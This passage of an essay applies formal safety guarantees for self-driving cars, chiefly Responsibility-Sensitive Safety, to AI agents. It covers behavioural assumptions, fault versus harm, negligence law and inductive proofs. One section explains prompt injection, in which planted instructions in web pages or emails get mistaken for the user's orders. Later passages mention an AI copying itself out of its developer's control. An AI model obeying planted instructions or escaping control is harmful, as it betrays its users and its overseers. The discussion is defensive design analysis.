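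With a limit that low, a car with the response time and brakes of the earlier example could follow about two metres behind another at the campus speed limit of 50 km/h. Although the proof would be valid, the first real emergency stop would probably cause a crash. Three quiet hours of recording show how people usually brake, but a reasonable worst case has to cover emergencies that such a short recording is likely to miss.

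Experts could follow IEEE 2846 and agree on which assumptions every specification for an AI agent must state before they agree on the values. Reviewers could then at least see when a specification leaves out an assumption.

### Modelling people as a set of possible behaviours

Guaranteed safe AI takes the same approach when the verifier checks a specification against everything a person might do. Dalrymple and colleagues prefer this to predicting what people will do because they doubt anyone can build a model of human behaviour that is both highly accurate and understandable. They note that such a model would itself be an artificial general intelligence.

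*Set-based Prediction of Traffic Participants Considering Occlusions and Traffic Rules* (Koschi and Althoff, 2020) describes software that calculates all the places other road users could reach in the next few moments. The software starts with the range of positions and speeds that the sensor readings allow, works out where each road user could go within physical limits, and removes places they could reach only by breaking certain traffic rules. It also adds "phantom" vehicles and pedestrians wherever real ones might be hidden. A planned path is safe if it never crosses these areas. The software can update its predictions 50 times a second, and Koschi and Althoff tried it on a BMW test car.

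With this method, leaving out a traffic rule enlarges the set of possible behaviours, which only makes the car more cautious than it needs to be. Adding a rule that people don't follow is dangerous, because the set then excludes things they actually do. Anyone unsure whether an assumption about other agents is true should therefore leave it out, and put it back only if the agent becomes too cautious to be useful.

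*Interaction-Aware Occupancy Prediction of Road Vehicles* argues against relying on probabilities for safety, because a car would need a crash probability of around one in ten billion over five seconds to do better than human drivers, and probabilities this small are difficult to verify. But allowing for every physically possible movement of other road users would block too much of the road, so the method starts by assuming that they obey the traffic rules. Predictions of likely movements are still useful for choosing a sensible manoeuvre. *SanDRA* (2025), a system in which a language model helps to make driving decisions, uses the most likely movements of other cars to handle interactions with them, and the full set of movements to check safety.

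A sceptic could reply that the sets still depend on probabilities but leave them unstated. Somebody has to decide which behaviours to leave out, and "reasonably foreseeable" is partly a judgement about how often things happen. Koschi and Althoff anticipate a similar complaint, that nobody is entitled to restrict what others may do. They answer that a guarantee under assumptions based on traffic law is better than no guarantee. This is a fair answer as long as someone also measures how often people behave in ways the set excludes, because without that figure the proof does not show how safe the car is in practice.

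### What an AI agent can assume

Some AI agents read a company's email, look up customer records and send replies. Such an agent deals with users, other companies' AI agents and sometimes attackers.

Physics supports many of the assumptions in RSS. For example, a driver can't brake harder than the tyres and road allow. Nothing comparable limits what someone can write in an email, so the agent's designer needs another mechanism to make each assumption true, or at least to deter others from violating it.

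| Who the agent faces | An assumption that is too generous | A possible reasonable worst case | What could support it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | Requests are clear and honest | Any message, including a mistaken or deceptive one, from someone who has logged in | Account security, and limits on what each account may access |
| Other AI agents | They have checked whatever they pass on | Any message that the shared format allows, true or false, up to a fixed number per minute | Signed messages and limits on their rate |
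| Attackers | They are rare and don't know how the agent works | Any text, written with full knowledge of the agent, anywhere that outsiders can write | Passwords, keys and access controls that text cannot change |

What an agent should assume about a user depends on the request. An agent that assumed every user was dishonest would be as useless as a car that kept a 68-metre gap in city traffic. It doesn't need to assume anything about a user's honesty to answer a question about opening hours, but it should allow for the possibility that someone asking for another person's address is lying. RSS similarly uses different assumptions for a residential street and a main road.

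Assumptions about other AI agents are harder to justify. Hasuo compares the assumptions in RSS to a contract, in which each road user must keep to the limits and may rely on everyone else to do the same. Under RSS, a car that assumes others will never brake harder than 8 m/s² must not brake harder than that itself. Traffic law and licensing back up this contract for drivers, but AI agents from different companies may have no common rules. A developer can also change an agent's behaviour overnight with an update, which would make earlier observations of it out of date.

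Relying on a chain of agents creates the same problem as following a car that hides a stationary car in front of it. If one agent summarises a document and a second acts on the summary, the second assumes that the first read the document properly. If both run on the same model, they may make the same mistakes, so the second is less likely to notice the first one's error.

### Attackers look for the edge of an assumption

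Drivers rarely try to find out how hard they must brake to make the car behind hit them, but an attacker has a strong incentive to look for the equivalent weakness in an AI agent. In a prompt injection, the attacker plants instructions in material the agent will read, such as a web page or an email, hoping the agent will treat them as orders from its user. If the designer assumed that outside text contains only information, the attack violates that assumption. The agent may follow every rule for handling its user's requests and still do harm, because it mistakes the attacker's instructions for the user's.

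A car maker can estimate how often drivers brake harder than 8 m/s² and expect the figure to be fairly stable. The frequency of an attack on an AI agent is less predictable because it depends on whether the attack works. Once somebody finds a successful attack, they can repeat it or share it, and an event that never happened during testing may happen thousands of times in a week.

It also weakens any guarantee calculated from the world model's error rate, because that rate has to hold for the inputs the agent will meet. An error rate measured on ordinary web pages doesn't predict the rate on pages that an attacker has chosen because the model is wrong about them. Dalrymple and colleagues make the related point that an adversary may be better than the testers at finding dangerous inputs.

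The specification should base its assumptions about attackers on what they *cannot* do, rather than on what they probably won't do. For example, it can assume that an outsider cannot sign a message with the company's key, because cryptography and careful key storage support that assumption. It should not rely on outsiders seldom putting instructions in invoices, because that may stop being true once an attacker has a reason to try it.

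People can also exploit an agent without breaking any of its safety assumptions. Under RSS, a car must brake for a pedestrian who steps out at a safe distance, even if the car has priority. Someone who knows this could step out repeatedly to hold up a driverless taxi. In 2023, protesters in San Francisco immobilised driverless taxis by putting traffic cones on their bonnets. In both cases the safety guarantee still holds, but the taxi is useless because its usefulness depended on an unwritten assumption that people would not try to stop it.

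If people start to drive more aggressively around self-driving cars, earlier test results lose their value, but the RSS proof still applies as long as drivers stay within the assumed limits. An advantage of proving a property for a whole set of behaviours is that the proof holds however often each behaviour occurs.

### Detecting a broken assumption

The monitors that Dalrymple and colleagues call for could work like this check on braking. The car tracks the speed of the vehicle in front, and if that speed falls by more than 8 m/s each second, the assumption about how hard that vehicle can brake has failed.

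*SPOT*, the CommonRoad prediction tool that Koschi and Althoff developed, handles such violations separately for each road user. If a driver breaks a traffic rule, SPOT drops the assumption that this driver will obey it. The area the driver might reach then grows, which leaves the self-driving car less room in which to plan. SPOT still assumes that everyone else will obey the rule, so one bad driver does not bring the car to a halt.

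The new, weaker assumption protects the car only from then on, so it may come too late to correct a position that the car took up while relying on the old one. Suppose the rear car in the 20 m/s example is 43 metres behind when the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. The safe distance for that braking rate is 48 metres, so the proof no longer rules out a crash. The rear car might still avoid one, because the proof's other assumptions were pessimistic. Even if the rear car accelerated throughout its response time, it would stop more than six metres short of the front car if it then braked at 5 m/s² instead of the required minimum of 4.

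When another road user fails to respond properly, RSS also requires the car to look for a manoeuvre that would avoid the collision if that road user kept the same acceleration or braking until they stopped. The car must take that manoeuvre if it can do so without breaking its duties to anyone else. This is much weaker than the original guarantee, which covered every behaviour within the limits, because it relies on a single prediction about someone who has just done something unexpected.

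For an AI agent, some broken assumptions are easy to detect. Software can check a signature or count incoming messages per minute. It is much harder to check that a web page contains no instructions aimed at the agent, because the software has to judge what the text means, and an attacker can keep rewriting the text until it passes. A designer may do better not to assume that a page is free of such instructions if outsiders can edit it. The guarantee then has to come from limits on what the agent can do after reading the page. For example, the agent might be free to summarise the page but need a person's approval before sending customer records to anyone.

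Dropping an assumption for one party at a time also works less well online. A car can keep watching a vehicle that misbehaved, but an online attacker can return with a new account or web address, so the agent may have to stop trusting a whole class of sources.

Another difficulty is that a broken assumption may go unnoticed for hours. Hard braking is visible almost immediately, but an agent might read a planted instruction in the morning and act on it in the afternoon. If a monitor catches the problem only then, the guarantee has been void since the morning, and someone has to review everything the agent wrote or sent in between. An agent may also have no equivalent of the six spare metres. A car can make up for a slightly wrong assumption by braking a little harder, but an agent can't get a customer's records back once it has emailed them to a stranger.

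## Deciding whether to promise no harm or no fault

After choosing what to assume about other people, a designer must decide what to promise under those assumptions. An outcome promise is that no harm will occur, whoever starts it. A responsibility promise is that the agent will follow a stated set of rules, so that if harm occurs, someone else has broken the rules that apply to them. RSS makes a responsibility promise.

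The second half of that promise needs its own proof. An agent can guarantee only that it follows the rules itself, and this guarantee is most useful if no harm can occur when every party follows them. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove that no two road users collide if all of them follow the RSS rules. Without a result like that, people could still get hurt even if everyone obeyed the rules.

### How RSS decides who is responsible

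Under RSS, a road user is responsible for a crash if they failed to make the proper response before it. On a road with several lanes, a situation is dangerous only when two cars are too close both lengthwise and sideways. To work out what each driver should have done, an investigator finds when the danger began and which of the two distances became unsafe last.

If the cars were side by side and one drifted across, the sideways distance became unsafe last. Both cars then have to stop moving towards each other, so a car that was already driving straight doesn't have to do anything. If one car was catching up with another in the same lane, the lengthwise distance became unsafe last, and the rear car has to brake.

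Responsibility for a crash doesn't always follow the right of way. Suppose a car is stuck in the middle of a junction after its light has turned red. A driver approaching on green has priority but must still stop if there is room, and is responsible for the crash if they drive on. But if a pedestrian steps out against a red light when an approaching car is already too close to stop, the driver is not responsible, because they were entitled to pass the crossing at normal speed.

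Hidden traffic can produce a crash with no clearly responsible party. In the earlier example of a leader that swerves around a stationary car at the last moment, the follower may hit that car without breaking any rule. The leader broke the rules but hit nothing, so Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues are unsure whether it is to blame for a crash between two other cars. The crash is consistent with their proof, since the leader did break a rule. But an investigator who looked only at the two damaged cars might find nobody at fault.

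### The duty to avoid someone else's crash

With only these rules, a car could let another drift into it and do nothing. The fifth rule of RSS removes that excuse by requiring a car to prevent any accident it can, unless doing so would cause a different one. The formal version works like this:

1. The situation is dangerous, and the other road user has not made the proper response.
2. The car makes a deliberately simple prediction, that the other road user will keep the same acceleration. If they are slowing down, they continue until they stop and then stay put. The car does this separately for lengthwise and sideways movement.
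3. The car looks for a manoeuvre, lasting a set time, that avoids a collision if the prediction is right. At the end of it, the situation must no longer be dangerous.
4. The car checks that the manoeuvre is "legal". Its opening acceleration and steering must respect the car's duties to everyone else nearby, and it must stay within set limits on braking, acceleration and sideways movement throughout.
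5. If a legal manoeuvre exists, the car must take one.

Suppose two cars, each five metres long, are exactly side by side at 20 m/s. One drifts sideways and will touch the other in 1.5 seconds. If the second car brakes at 6 m/s², by then it will have slowed to 11 m/s and dropped back 6.75 metres, leaving a gap of 1.75 metres. With the response time and braking values used earlier, the safe distance at those speeds is less than half a metre, so the manoeuvre passes. Swerving away might also work, unless there is a car in the next lane.

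The rule narrows the gap between blame and outcome, because a car can now be responsible for a crash that someone else started. A car can still crash without being at fault if it is boxed in and has no legal manoeuvre, or if the simple prediction is wrong about a driver who is already behaving oddly.

The rule also covers only crashes that the car can avoid altogether. In *Proveably Safe Self Driving Cars*, Manheim hopes that a self-driving car would get out of the way of a speeding vehicle even if it then hit a different car, provided this reduced the damage. RSS forbids this if the swerve breaks the car's duty to the third vehicle. A promise about outcomes would force the designer to compare the two crashes and decide whose safety to give up.

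### Why the responsibility promise suits driving

A car can keep a promise never to be at fault in a crash, but no car on a busy highway can promise never to be in one. The problem with promising outcomes gets worse as an agent's powers grow. To guarantee that no harm occurs around it, an agent would have to be able to stop everyone else from causing any. Replying to critics under his post, Manheim said this demand leads towards a universal dictator. The need for such control over people is a serious objection to broad outcome promises for AI.

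The promise is also easy to audit. An investigator needs a log of positions and speeds and the agreed constants, and two investigators with the same log should reach the same answer. They don't have to work out what a driver intended or what would have happened if the driver had acted differently. They can also use ordinary driving as evidence, even from a car that has never crashed.

Finally, a promise of no fault fits how people judge drivers. Manheim points out that people call someone a safe driver for driving defensively, even though another car could still hit them. If a vandal removes a stop sign, people don't blame the driver who fails to stop. The vandal can face legal action, and an insurer can refuse to cover damage that someone caused on purpose.

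One reader of the post objected that people care about outcomes, not responsibility. He added that a car could drive recklessly near pedestrians and still comply with RSS if its assumptions about them were wrong. Manheim replied that RSS already requires extra care on residential streets. The reader was right about the danger of bad assumptions, but they would also undermine a promise of no harm, since a proof that no pedestrian will get hurt fails if it rests on false assumptions about how pedestrians move.

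### Where it falls short for AI agents

Much of the harm an AI agent might do would depend on someone else's decision to act on its advice or run its code. Manheim concedes that an AI system that explained how to make a bioweapon would not itself have caused harm, only enabled someone else to, and that the guarantee in such cases has to be much stronger than a promise not to cause harm. A designer can partly fix this by adding a duty not to assist, as criminal law does. RSS could mostly do without such a duty, because little happens between a driver's mistake and the crash it causes.

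Small contributions can also add up to harm. Another reader of Manheim's post listed ten ways to misuse self-driving cars, including taking control of many vehicles to block roads. A hundred cars stopped in a traffic jam may each be following every RSS rule while together they block an ambulance. Manheim suggested locking the ignition of cars that attackers have taken over, but that would not help if the cars' rightful owner ordered them to block the road.

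AI agents are easy to run in large numbers, which makes it more likely that they will cause harm together even though each one follows its rules. Suppose 10,000 agents each send a hospital's booking site three requests a minute. Nobody would blame a single user for sending that many, but the site receives 500 requests a second and may stop working. RSS is designed so that no crashes occur if every car complies, and the agents' rules give no such guarantee against this harm. Preventing it requires a limit on the agents' combined requests, enforced by someone who can see the total.

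Agents can also do things for which no settled norm exists, such as starting copies of themselves or negotiating with thousands of people at once. Manheim concedes that the risks of autonomous AI need new rules. Until people write them, an agent can take such actions without breaking any rule. RSS doesn't restrict a car outside dangerous situations, which is reasonable because a century of driving has revealed most of the dangers. For unfamiliar actions, a designer should reverse this default and forbid whatever the rules don't cover.

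The last problem with promising only no fault is that some harms are too large to compensate. After a car crash, an insurer can compensate the victim and the manufacturer can correct the software. No company could compensate everyone harmed by a pandemic, and assigning blame would not bring back the dead. For harms like these, it makes more sense to promise an outcome, provided the designer can control it. Manheim mentions guarantees that an AI system will not copy itself out of its developer's control or gain access rights that nobody gave it. These promises concern the state of a computer system, which is a much smaller thing to model than society. He admits that such guarantees would not stop a strongly superhuman AI from finding "devious edge cases" or exploiting new physics.

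A single specification can contain both kinds of promise. An agent that buys laboratory supplies could promise that no DNA order leaves the system unscreened, whatever its user says. For late deliveries and disputed invoices, it could promise only to follow reasonable purchasing rules.

### Defining harm by what would have happened otherwise

Another approach is to define harm mathematically and forbid the agent to cause it. The guaranteed safe AI paper by Dalrymple and colleagues outlines such a definition, based on work by Joseph Halpern, Sander Beckers and their co-authors. Halpern is also one of Dalrymple's co-authors.

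The definition uses a causal model, which is a set of variables with equations that describe how some of them determine others. To work out what would have happened otherwise, one directly sets a variable to a different value and recalculates the variables that depend on it. In simplified form, one event rather than another caused an outcome if the outcome would have been different had the other event happened instead.

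Harm requires two further ingredients. Each outcome has a utility, a score from 0 to 1 for how good it is, and the model includes a default utility that represents what is normal in the situation. An action causes harm if both of these conditions hold:

- The outcome is worse than the default.
- A different action would have led to a better outcome.

Suppose an agent arranges medicine deliveries. On-time delivery scores 0.9, late delivery scores 0.4, and the default is 0.8. If the agent picks a slow courier when a fast one was available, the late delivery counts as harm. If a snowstorm has stopped every courier, the outcome is just as bad, but the agent didn't cause it. If the medicine arrives on time and the agent could have added a free consultation worth another 0.1, the patient has missed a benefit but suffered no harm.

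The default utility sets the standard for harm, much as "reasonable" sets the standard in the duty of care. Somebody has to choose its value, and a lower value excuses more bad outcomes. The definition handles harm that passes through other people better than RSS does. If an agent explains how to make a weapon, and a person uses it in an attack that would not have happened had the agent refused, then under the definition the agent caused harm.

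But the simplified test is unreliable when there is more than one sufficient cause. If the attacker could have got the same instructions from another AI system, refusing would have made no difference, so by this test the agent did not cause the harm. Similarly, if 100 cars block a street that 60 would have closed, removing any one car leaves the street blocked, so by this test no single car caused the harm.

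Dalrymple and colleagues note that the full definition of causation is more complicated than this version. They call the definition of harm a starting point and admit that applying it in a complex world model would be, "to put it mildly, a challenge". Besides a log, an auditor would need a model good enough to predict what people would have done if the agent had acted differently.

### Learning responsibility from how people drive

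RSS assigns responsibility by fixed rules. In *Towards Data-Driven Synthesis of Autonomous Vehicle Safety Concepts*, Leung, Bajcsy and colleagues (2021) criticise existing safety models, including RSS, for treating responsibility too rigidly. For example, crossing into the oncoming lane is normally irresponsible but may be acceptable briefly if something is blocking the road.

Leung and colleagues treat an encounter between two cars as a game and calculate the positions from which one car cannot avoid a collision, given what the other might do. Limiting how sharply the calculation lets a car steer or accelerate changes that car's share of responsibility. In their merging example, the car already in the lane has tighter limits, so more responsibility falls on the car that is joining. They set these limits by hand but hoped others would learn them from data. They suggested asking people whether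 a manoeuvre was acceptable and what the driver should have done instead, because recordings of traffic may not show this.

Remy, Chang and Leung (2026), in *Learning Probabilistic Responsibility Allocations for Multi-Agent Interactions*, did learn shares from data, though from recordings of traffic rather than people's judgements. They define a driver's responsibility as how far the driver departs from what they would like to do in order to keep everyone safe. Each driver has a weight γ. The model chooses the drivers' actions u to minimise, subject to a safety condition, a sum whose main part is:

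γ₁(u₁ − desired u₁)² + γ₂(u₂ − desired u₂)² + …

A higher weight penalizes a driver's change of course more heavily, so that driver carries *less* responsibility. Suppose safety requires two drivers to decelerate by a combined 3 m/s², and their weights are 0.8 and 0.2. Ignoring the smaller terms, the first driver decelerates by 0.6 m/s² and the second by 2.4 m/s².

No dataset records the true weights, so the software estimates them, calculates how the cars would move under those estimates, and compares the result with their actual movement. The researchers used five minutes of drone footage from one intersection and assumed that every driver wanted to travel at 10 m/s. In one case, the estimated weights gave more responsibility to a car that arrived later than to one already waiting, as most people would expect.

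Five versions of the model predicted the cars' positions over one second with an average error of 18 to 22 centimetres. Assuming that all drivers did what they wanted gave an error of 41 centimetres. A similar network that predicted acceleration directly, without using responsibility, had the lowest error, at 14 centimetres. The responsibility weights therefore captured something about how drivers interact, but good predictions alone don't show that the weights are right.

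More basically, these weights describe who gives way rather than who should. If an aggressive driver forces everyone else to brake, the others will appear more responsible because they adjusted more. The method could help find places where RSS assumes behaviour that real drivers rarely show. It would be a poor basis for assigning blame, especially among AI agents, whose habits with one another may not deserve to become norms.

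### Negligence when an AI agent does the damage

Courts already have a way to decide who is at fault when a new kind of machine injures someone. In *Foreseeing the Unforeseeable*, Abungu (2026) examines how American negligence law would apply when an AI agent directly injures someone, considering only personal injury claims against developers. In one of his examples, an agent that controls household devices turns on an electric stove while the resident is asleep, and the resident is burned.

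The resident would have to prove that the developer owed them a duty of care, that it breached that duty, that they were injured, that the breach in fact caused the injury, and that the link between the two was close enough to justify liability (proximate cause). Whether the developer could have foreseen the harm can matter to duty, breach and proximate cause.

Whether the accident was foreseeable depends largely on how each side describes it. The developer may argue that nobody could have foreseen the odd chain of steps that led the agent to turn on the stove that night. The resident may answer that anyone could foresee a fire if an unpredictable agent controls a stove. If courts accept the developer's narrow description, developers could escape liability for many AI accidents simply because the agents are hard to predict.

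Abungu argues that developers should not benefit from this unpredictability, because it results from their decision to use complex neural networks for performance when more transparent methods exist. This argument is weaker for general-purpose agents, since nobody knows how to build one from simple decision trees. But developers and their customers still choose whether to put an opaque agent in charge of a stove, which supports much the same conclusion.

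His proposed reform focuses on duty, which a judge decides and which can end a case before a jury hears it. Some states, such as Oregon, effectively presume that the harm was foreseeable when deciding duty, and he would keep their rule. Iowa and Nebraska also presume a duty but let policy reasons override it, which he would allow only in extraordinary cases. New York courts examine the particular facts, which he thinks makes it too easy to dismiss a claim early. He would have them ask instead whether the injury belongs to a broad foreseeable category, such as physical injury from a malfunctioning or misused agent.

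Abungu would leave breach and proximate cause to juries under the existing rules. For breach, the exact injury doesn't have to be foreseeable. If two people drive home equally drunk and one hits a mailbox while the other kills two teenagers, both were equally negligent. Proximate cause is stricter, and a claim may fail at that stage if the type of injury or the chain of events that led to it was unexpected.

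Some tort scholars object that liability for unforeseeable harm cannot make anyone more careful. Abungu answers that developers could still argue at the later stages that the harm was unforeseeable, and that the threat of liability may encourage safer designs in general.

RSS defines in advance what a driver must foresee by setting numbers such as the hardest braking to expect. A specification for an AI agent should not define foreseeable harm as a short list of known failures, because a promise to avoid fault would then be easy to keep and nearly worthless. Such a list would also offer little protection in court, since an industry's usual practice can fall short of reasonable care. RSS assigns responsibility to a car, but an injured person needs to know which company or person will pay.

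### Building agents to obey the law

Liability puts pressure on developers, but their agents may still break the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes designing AI agents to obey human laws, because capable agents could do things that would be crimes or torts if a person did them. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) applies the idea to government, arguing that agents there should obey the law even when someone instructs them not to.

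The proposal gives AI agents legal duties without making them legal persons or giving them a person's full rights. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, identifies this as its central innovation. The idea is still at an early stage. O'Keefe, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI*, report on discussions among more than forty scholars but do not claim that the scholars reached a consensus.

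Obeying the law is a responsibility promise with a ready-made set of rules, but the designer still has to choose which laws to include. *Law-Following AI 1*, an earlier forum post, limits the idea to "some defined set" of human-made rules and does not argue that AI should follow every law. A commenter objected that an AI system that followed human preferences would obey any obviously good law anyway. That may be true, but people's preferences are much harder for an auditor to establish than what a law says.

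Compared with RSS, a promise to follow the law covers more of the harm that other people cause with the agent's help, because the law often forbids helping someone commit a crime. It covers less of the harm from actions that no legislature has considered. A law-following agent could start a million copies of itself wherever no law forbids it, so its designer would have to prohibit that separately.

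## Proving that the rule holds over time and among many agents

Whatever rules a designer chooses, someone has to show that following them prevents harm for as long as the agent runs. Checking each moment separately can't show this. Suppose two cars are 20 metres apart, both travelling at 20 m/s, so the gap isn't shrinking. The rear car can brake at only 4 m/s², so it needs 50 metres to stop, even if it responds instantly. If the front car now brakes at 8 m/s², it will stop after 25 metres, which leaves the rear car only 45 metres, and the rear car will hit it. A program that checked only for contact would report no problem until the impact.

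This is one of the butterfly effects that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues designed RSS to avoid. Closing the gap looked harmless at the time, perhaps several minutes earlier. Simulating every possible future would catch the problem in principle, but there are far too many to simulate. If a car chooses from 100 combinations of forward and sideways acceleration ten times a second, it has 10²⁰⁰ possible plans for the next ten seconds, not counting what other drivers might do.

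### How the proof works for one car behind another

RSS avoids this search by using induction. In a proof by induction, one shows that something is true at the start and that each step keeps it true. The single-lane proof constructs a series of safe moments and shows that no crash can happen between one and the next:

1. The rear car begins at rest. RSS forbids it to set off in a dangerous situation, so the gap is safe when it starts to move.
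2. The cars drive on until the gap first becomes shorter than the safe distance. They can't crash before then, because the gap has to pass through the safe distance on its way to zero. If the situation never becomes dangerous, they never crash.
3. Once the situation is dangerous, the rear car makes the proper response. At that instant the gap equals the safe distance. By definition, this is enough for a car that responds properly to stop without a collision, provided the front car brakes no harder than its limit.
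4. The response continues until the gap is safe again or the rear car has stopped. A stopped car must wait until the gap is safe before it moves off, and the car in front can't roll back into it because the model assumes at this stage that nobody reverses. In both cases the cars reach another safe moment without a crash, and the argument returns to step 2.

The argument covers a minute of driving or a lifetime of it, and nobody has to predict when the front car will brake.

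Behind the proof is an invariant, a condition that stays true at every permitted step once it is true. "The cars are not touching" is not an invariant, as the 20-metre example shows. Strauss and Mitsch (2023), in *Slow Down, Move Over*, use a stronger condition, which is that the rear car would come to rest behind the point where the front car would come to rest. If x and y are the positions of the rear and front cars, and the other symbols are the same as before, the condition is:

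x + v²/(2b) ≤ y + u²/(2B)

Braking keeps this condition true. If the rear car brakes at b or harder, its predicted stopping point doesn't move forward, and if the front car brakes at B or less, its stopping point doesn't move back, so the two points can't cross.

The safe distance includes enough room for the response time. In the earlier example, the cars start 43 metres apart at 20 m/s. After the worst possible half-second, the rear car has sped up to 21.5 m/s and needs 57.8 metres to stop. The front car is 41.8 metres ahead, has slowed to 16 m/s and needs another 16 metres to stop. Both cars would therefore stop at the same point, so the rear car has no margin left but can still stop in time.

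### One limit for each nearby car

A car on a busy highway has to avoid several others at once. RSS calculates a separate limit on the car's acceleration for each neighbouring car. Its designers call this a "star-shape" calculation because it follows lines from one car to each of its neighbours. For instance, a car close in front may require braking at 4 m/s² or harder, while one further off allows acceleration of up to 3 m/s². The car satisfies all the limits by obeying the strictest one.

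This keeps the calculation small, because each additional neighbour adds only one more limit. Considering all the cars together would take far more computation. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues estimate that a very crude description of one car, with ten possible values for each of six measurements, has a million states, so five cars would have 10³⁰.

The method works because these limits all set a *highest* permitted acceleration. A car also has a lowest permitted acceleration, because it must not brake harder than the maximum that drivers behind it rely on. With the earlier values, a car between two others may have to brake at 4 m/s² or more for the one in front, but at no more than 8 m/s² for the one behind. Any rate from 4 to 8 m/s² satisfies both limits, but no rate would if regulators set the required braking above the permitted maximum.

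This arrangement is why RSS gives a car no duty to speed up when another approaches fast from behind. If it had that duty and the car ahead braked at the same moment, its two duties would conflict, and engineers would need to consider all three cars together and find another method of proof. Under the fifth rule, which restores part of that duty, a car may have to speed away from a driver who has failed to brake, but only if this doesn't break its duty to the car in front.

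The fifth rule can still lead to a conflict when two drivers break the rules at once. Suppose one car drifts in from the left, slightly ahead, while another drifts in from the right, slightly behind. The driver between them may be able to avoid the first by braking and the second by accelerating. The paper defines the duty to evade for one rule-breaker at a time and doesn't say which car should take priority.

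### Why junctions need right of way

Junctions create conflicts even when everyone behaves well. On a straight road, "stop moving sideways" means the same thing for every car. Where two roads with different shapes overlap, a car may have to go straight to avoid moving sideways towards one neighbour and follow a curve to avoid moving sideways towards another, and it can't do both.

At a T-junction, a car approaching on the side road is moving sideways at high speed relative to the main road. A driver on the main road would therefore have to slow down for every such car, including those about to stop at the stop sign.

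RSS resolves these cases by giving one route priority. If the car without priority can still stop before it enters the other route, the distance counts as safe and the car with priority can drive normally. If it can no longer stop in time, the distance is still safe if one car is clearly ahead and the other can brake behind it. If neither condition holds, the distance is safe only when the two cars cannot reach the same point at the same time.

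A car always responds to danger with some form of braking, either along its own route or across it. Braking for one car never prevents braking for another, so the star-shape calculation works again. If a driver can't tell which way another car will turn, they must respond properly for every route that car might take.

The same principle applies in a parking lot, where there are no lanes. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues require that the proper response not depend on where the other car is. A rule such as "steer away from the other car" would fail with two other cars, because steering away from one could mean steering towards the other. For the same reason, any rule that has to work among many agents should define an agent's response by what that agent itself is doing.

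### What follows if everyone complies

The single-lane proof shows that one careful car won't hit the car in front. The broader theorem covers everyone on the road. In its simpler version, no two cars collide if all the lanes have the same shape and every car makes the proper response whenever a situation is dangerous. The proof applies the same induction to each pair of cars, and it depends on no car ever receiving contradictory instructions.

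A second version allows for road users who can't see each other. Its proof is an induction on distance. Two road users ten centimetres apart must be able to see each other. If two road users further apart can't see each other, a third must be between them. The third is closer to each of them than they are to each other, so by the previous step it behaves properly towards both. The proof's conclusion is therefore that the hidden pair will behave as though they could see each other.

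That argument has a gap because it assumes that whatever blocks the view is another road user. In one of the paper's own examples, a building blocks the view at a junction. Safety then depends on each driver staying below the speed that others assume. The proof doesn't work through this case, although the theorem may well still hold.

The theorem also assumes that all road users keep to compatible limits, that brakes work, and that sensors are accurate. Real roads will not meet these conditions for a long time. A compliant car among careless drivers has only the narrower guarantee that it won't hit the car in front as long as that car stays within the braking limit and doesn't reverse.

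### Making the logic explicit

In 2022, Hasuo sought to give RSS firmer logical foundations. In his account, a safety rule consists of a condition that a car can check at a given moment and a response it can carry out from then on. The rule is safe if starting the response while the condition is true never leads to a collision. Once this is proved, checking the condition now is enough to establish that the response will avoid a collision later.

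He then proves that any journey is free of collisions if, at every moment, either the condition of some safe rule is true or the car is carrying out a response that it began while the matching condition was true. An auditor could check a log for this and find any moment that no rule covers.

Hasuo describes a contract between road users that requires two proofs. The safety proof assumes that other drivers keep to the contract, and a second proof must show that the car itself does. Logicians call this assume-guarantee reasoning. Hasuo can argue only informally that the car keeps to the contract, because principles such as "don't cut in recklessly" have no formal definition until someone writes one for a particular situation.

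Hasuo stresses that the distance formula assumes the front car may brake harder than the rear car has to. Suppose instead that a rear car travelling at 30 m/s brakes at 8 m/s², while a front car travelling at 10 m/s can brake at no more than 2 m/s². Ignoring response time, they need about 56 and 25 metres to stop, so a gap of 32 metres looks sufficient. But the rear car gains about 33 metres on the front car before slowing to the same speed, so they collide while both are still moving.

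Hasuo sees coverage as the main obstacle, because researchers have to write and prove rules for each of a huge number of driving situations. He still thinks the effort is worthwhile because a proved rule stays proved and anyone can reuse it for decades. He also warns that researchers wrote the existing proofs by hand, and that people make mistakes in such proofs, especially when the situations are complex.

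### What the KeYmaera X study proved and tested

Strauss and Mitsch used KeYmaera X, a program that checks proofs about systems combining computer decisions with continuous physical motion. They proved that two cars following RSS don't collide, whether they travel in the same direction or approach each other in one lane. The proofs represent the braking limits and response time as symbols, so they hold for every set of values that meets the stated conditions.

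The safe distance is also provably no longer than it needs to be. If the starting gap is any shorter, some permitted behaviour ends in a collision. This matters for the trade-off between safety and usefulness because no other formula can safely allow closer following unless an assumption changes.

RSS permits a range of accelerations, but software has to pick one. Strauss and Mitsch therefore proved that an example controller for normal driving always chooses from that range. They also defined a translation from such controllers into Python and proved that it preserves safety. In the translation proof, they treat the computer's rounded numbers as exact, an approximation they say other methods can remove.

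In simulation, a deliberately faulty controller kept accelerating for one time step too long. A monitor derived from the proved model raised an alarm at that step. The rear car then hit the front car, but it would have avoided the crash if it had begun the proper response when the alarm sounded.

The study by Strauss and Mitsch covers only two cars at a time and excludes sideways movement. Sideways movement is harder because a car can drift left and then right without stopping, whereas it must stop before reversing. The universal theorem for multi-lane roads therefore goes well beyond what Strauss and Mitsch checked by machine.

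### What an AI agent's task would need

An AI agent that manages a company's servers might delete some old backups to free up space, and nothing breaks. A month later a disk fails, and the company discovers that those backups were the only good copies of its customer database. This is a butterfly effect, and a daily check for missing data would have passed until the disk failed.

A suitable invariant might be that every database has at least two backups, in separate places, that someone has successfully restored. To prove that the agent maintains this invariant, its designer needs several things that are available in driving.

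The first is a state the agent can measure. Software can count backups and record when each last passed a restoration test. The state must also include actions already under way, just as a car's state includes its speed as well as its position. If another deletion is waiting in a queue, a count of the files that exist now overstates how many will remain.

The agent also needs a response that works from every state it may enter. In this example, it can refuse to delete anything more, much as a car can brake, although refusing to act can do harm in some tasks. Creating another copy does not meet this requirement if a backup takes six hours, because it is no use once the disk has started to fail.

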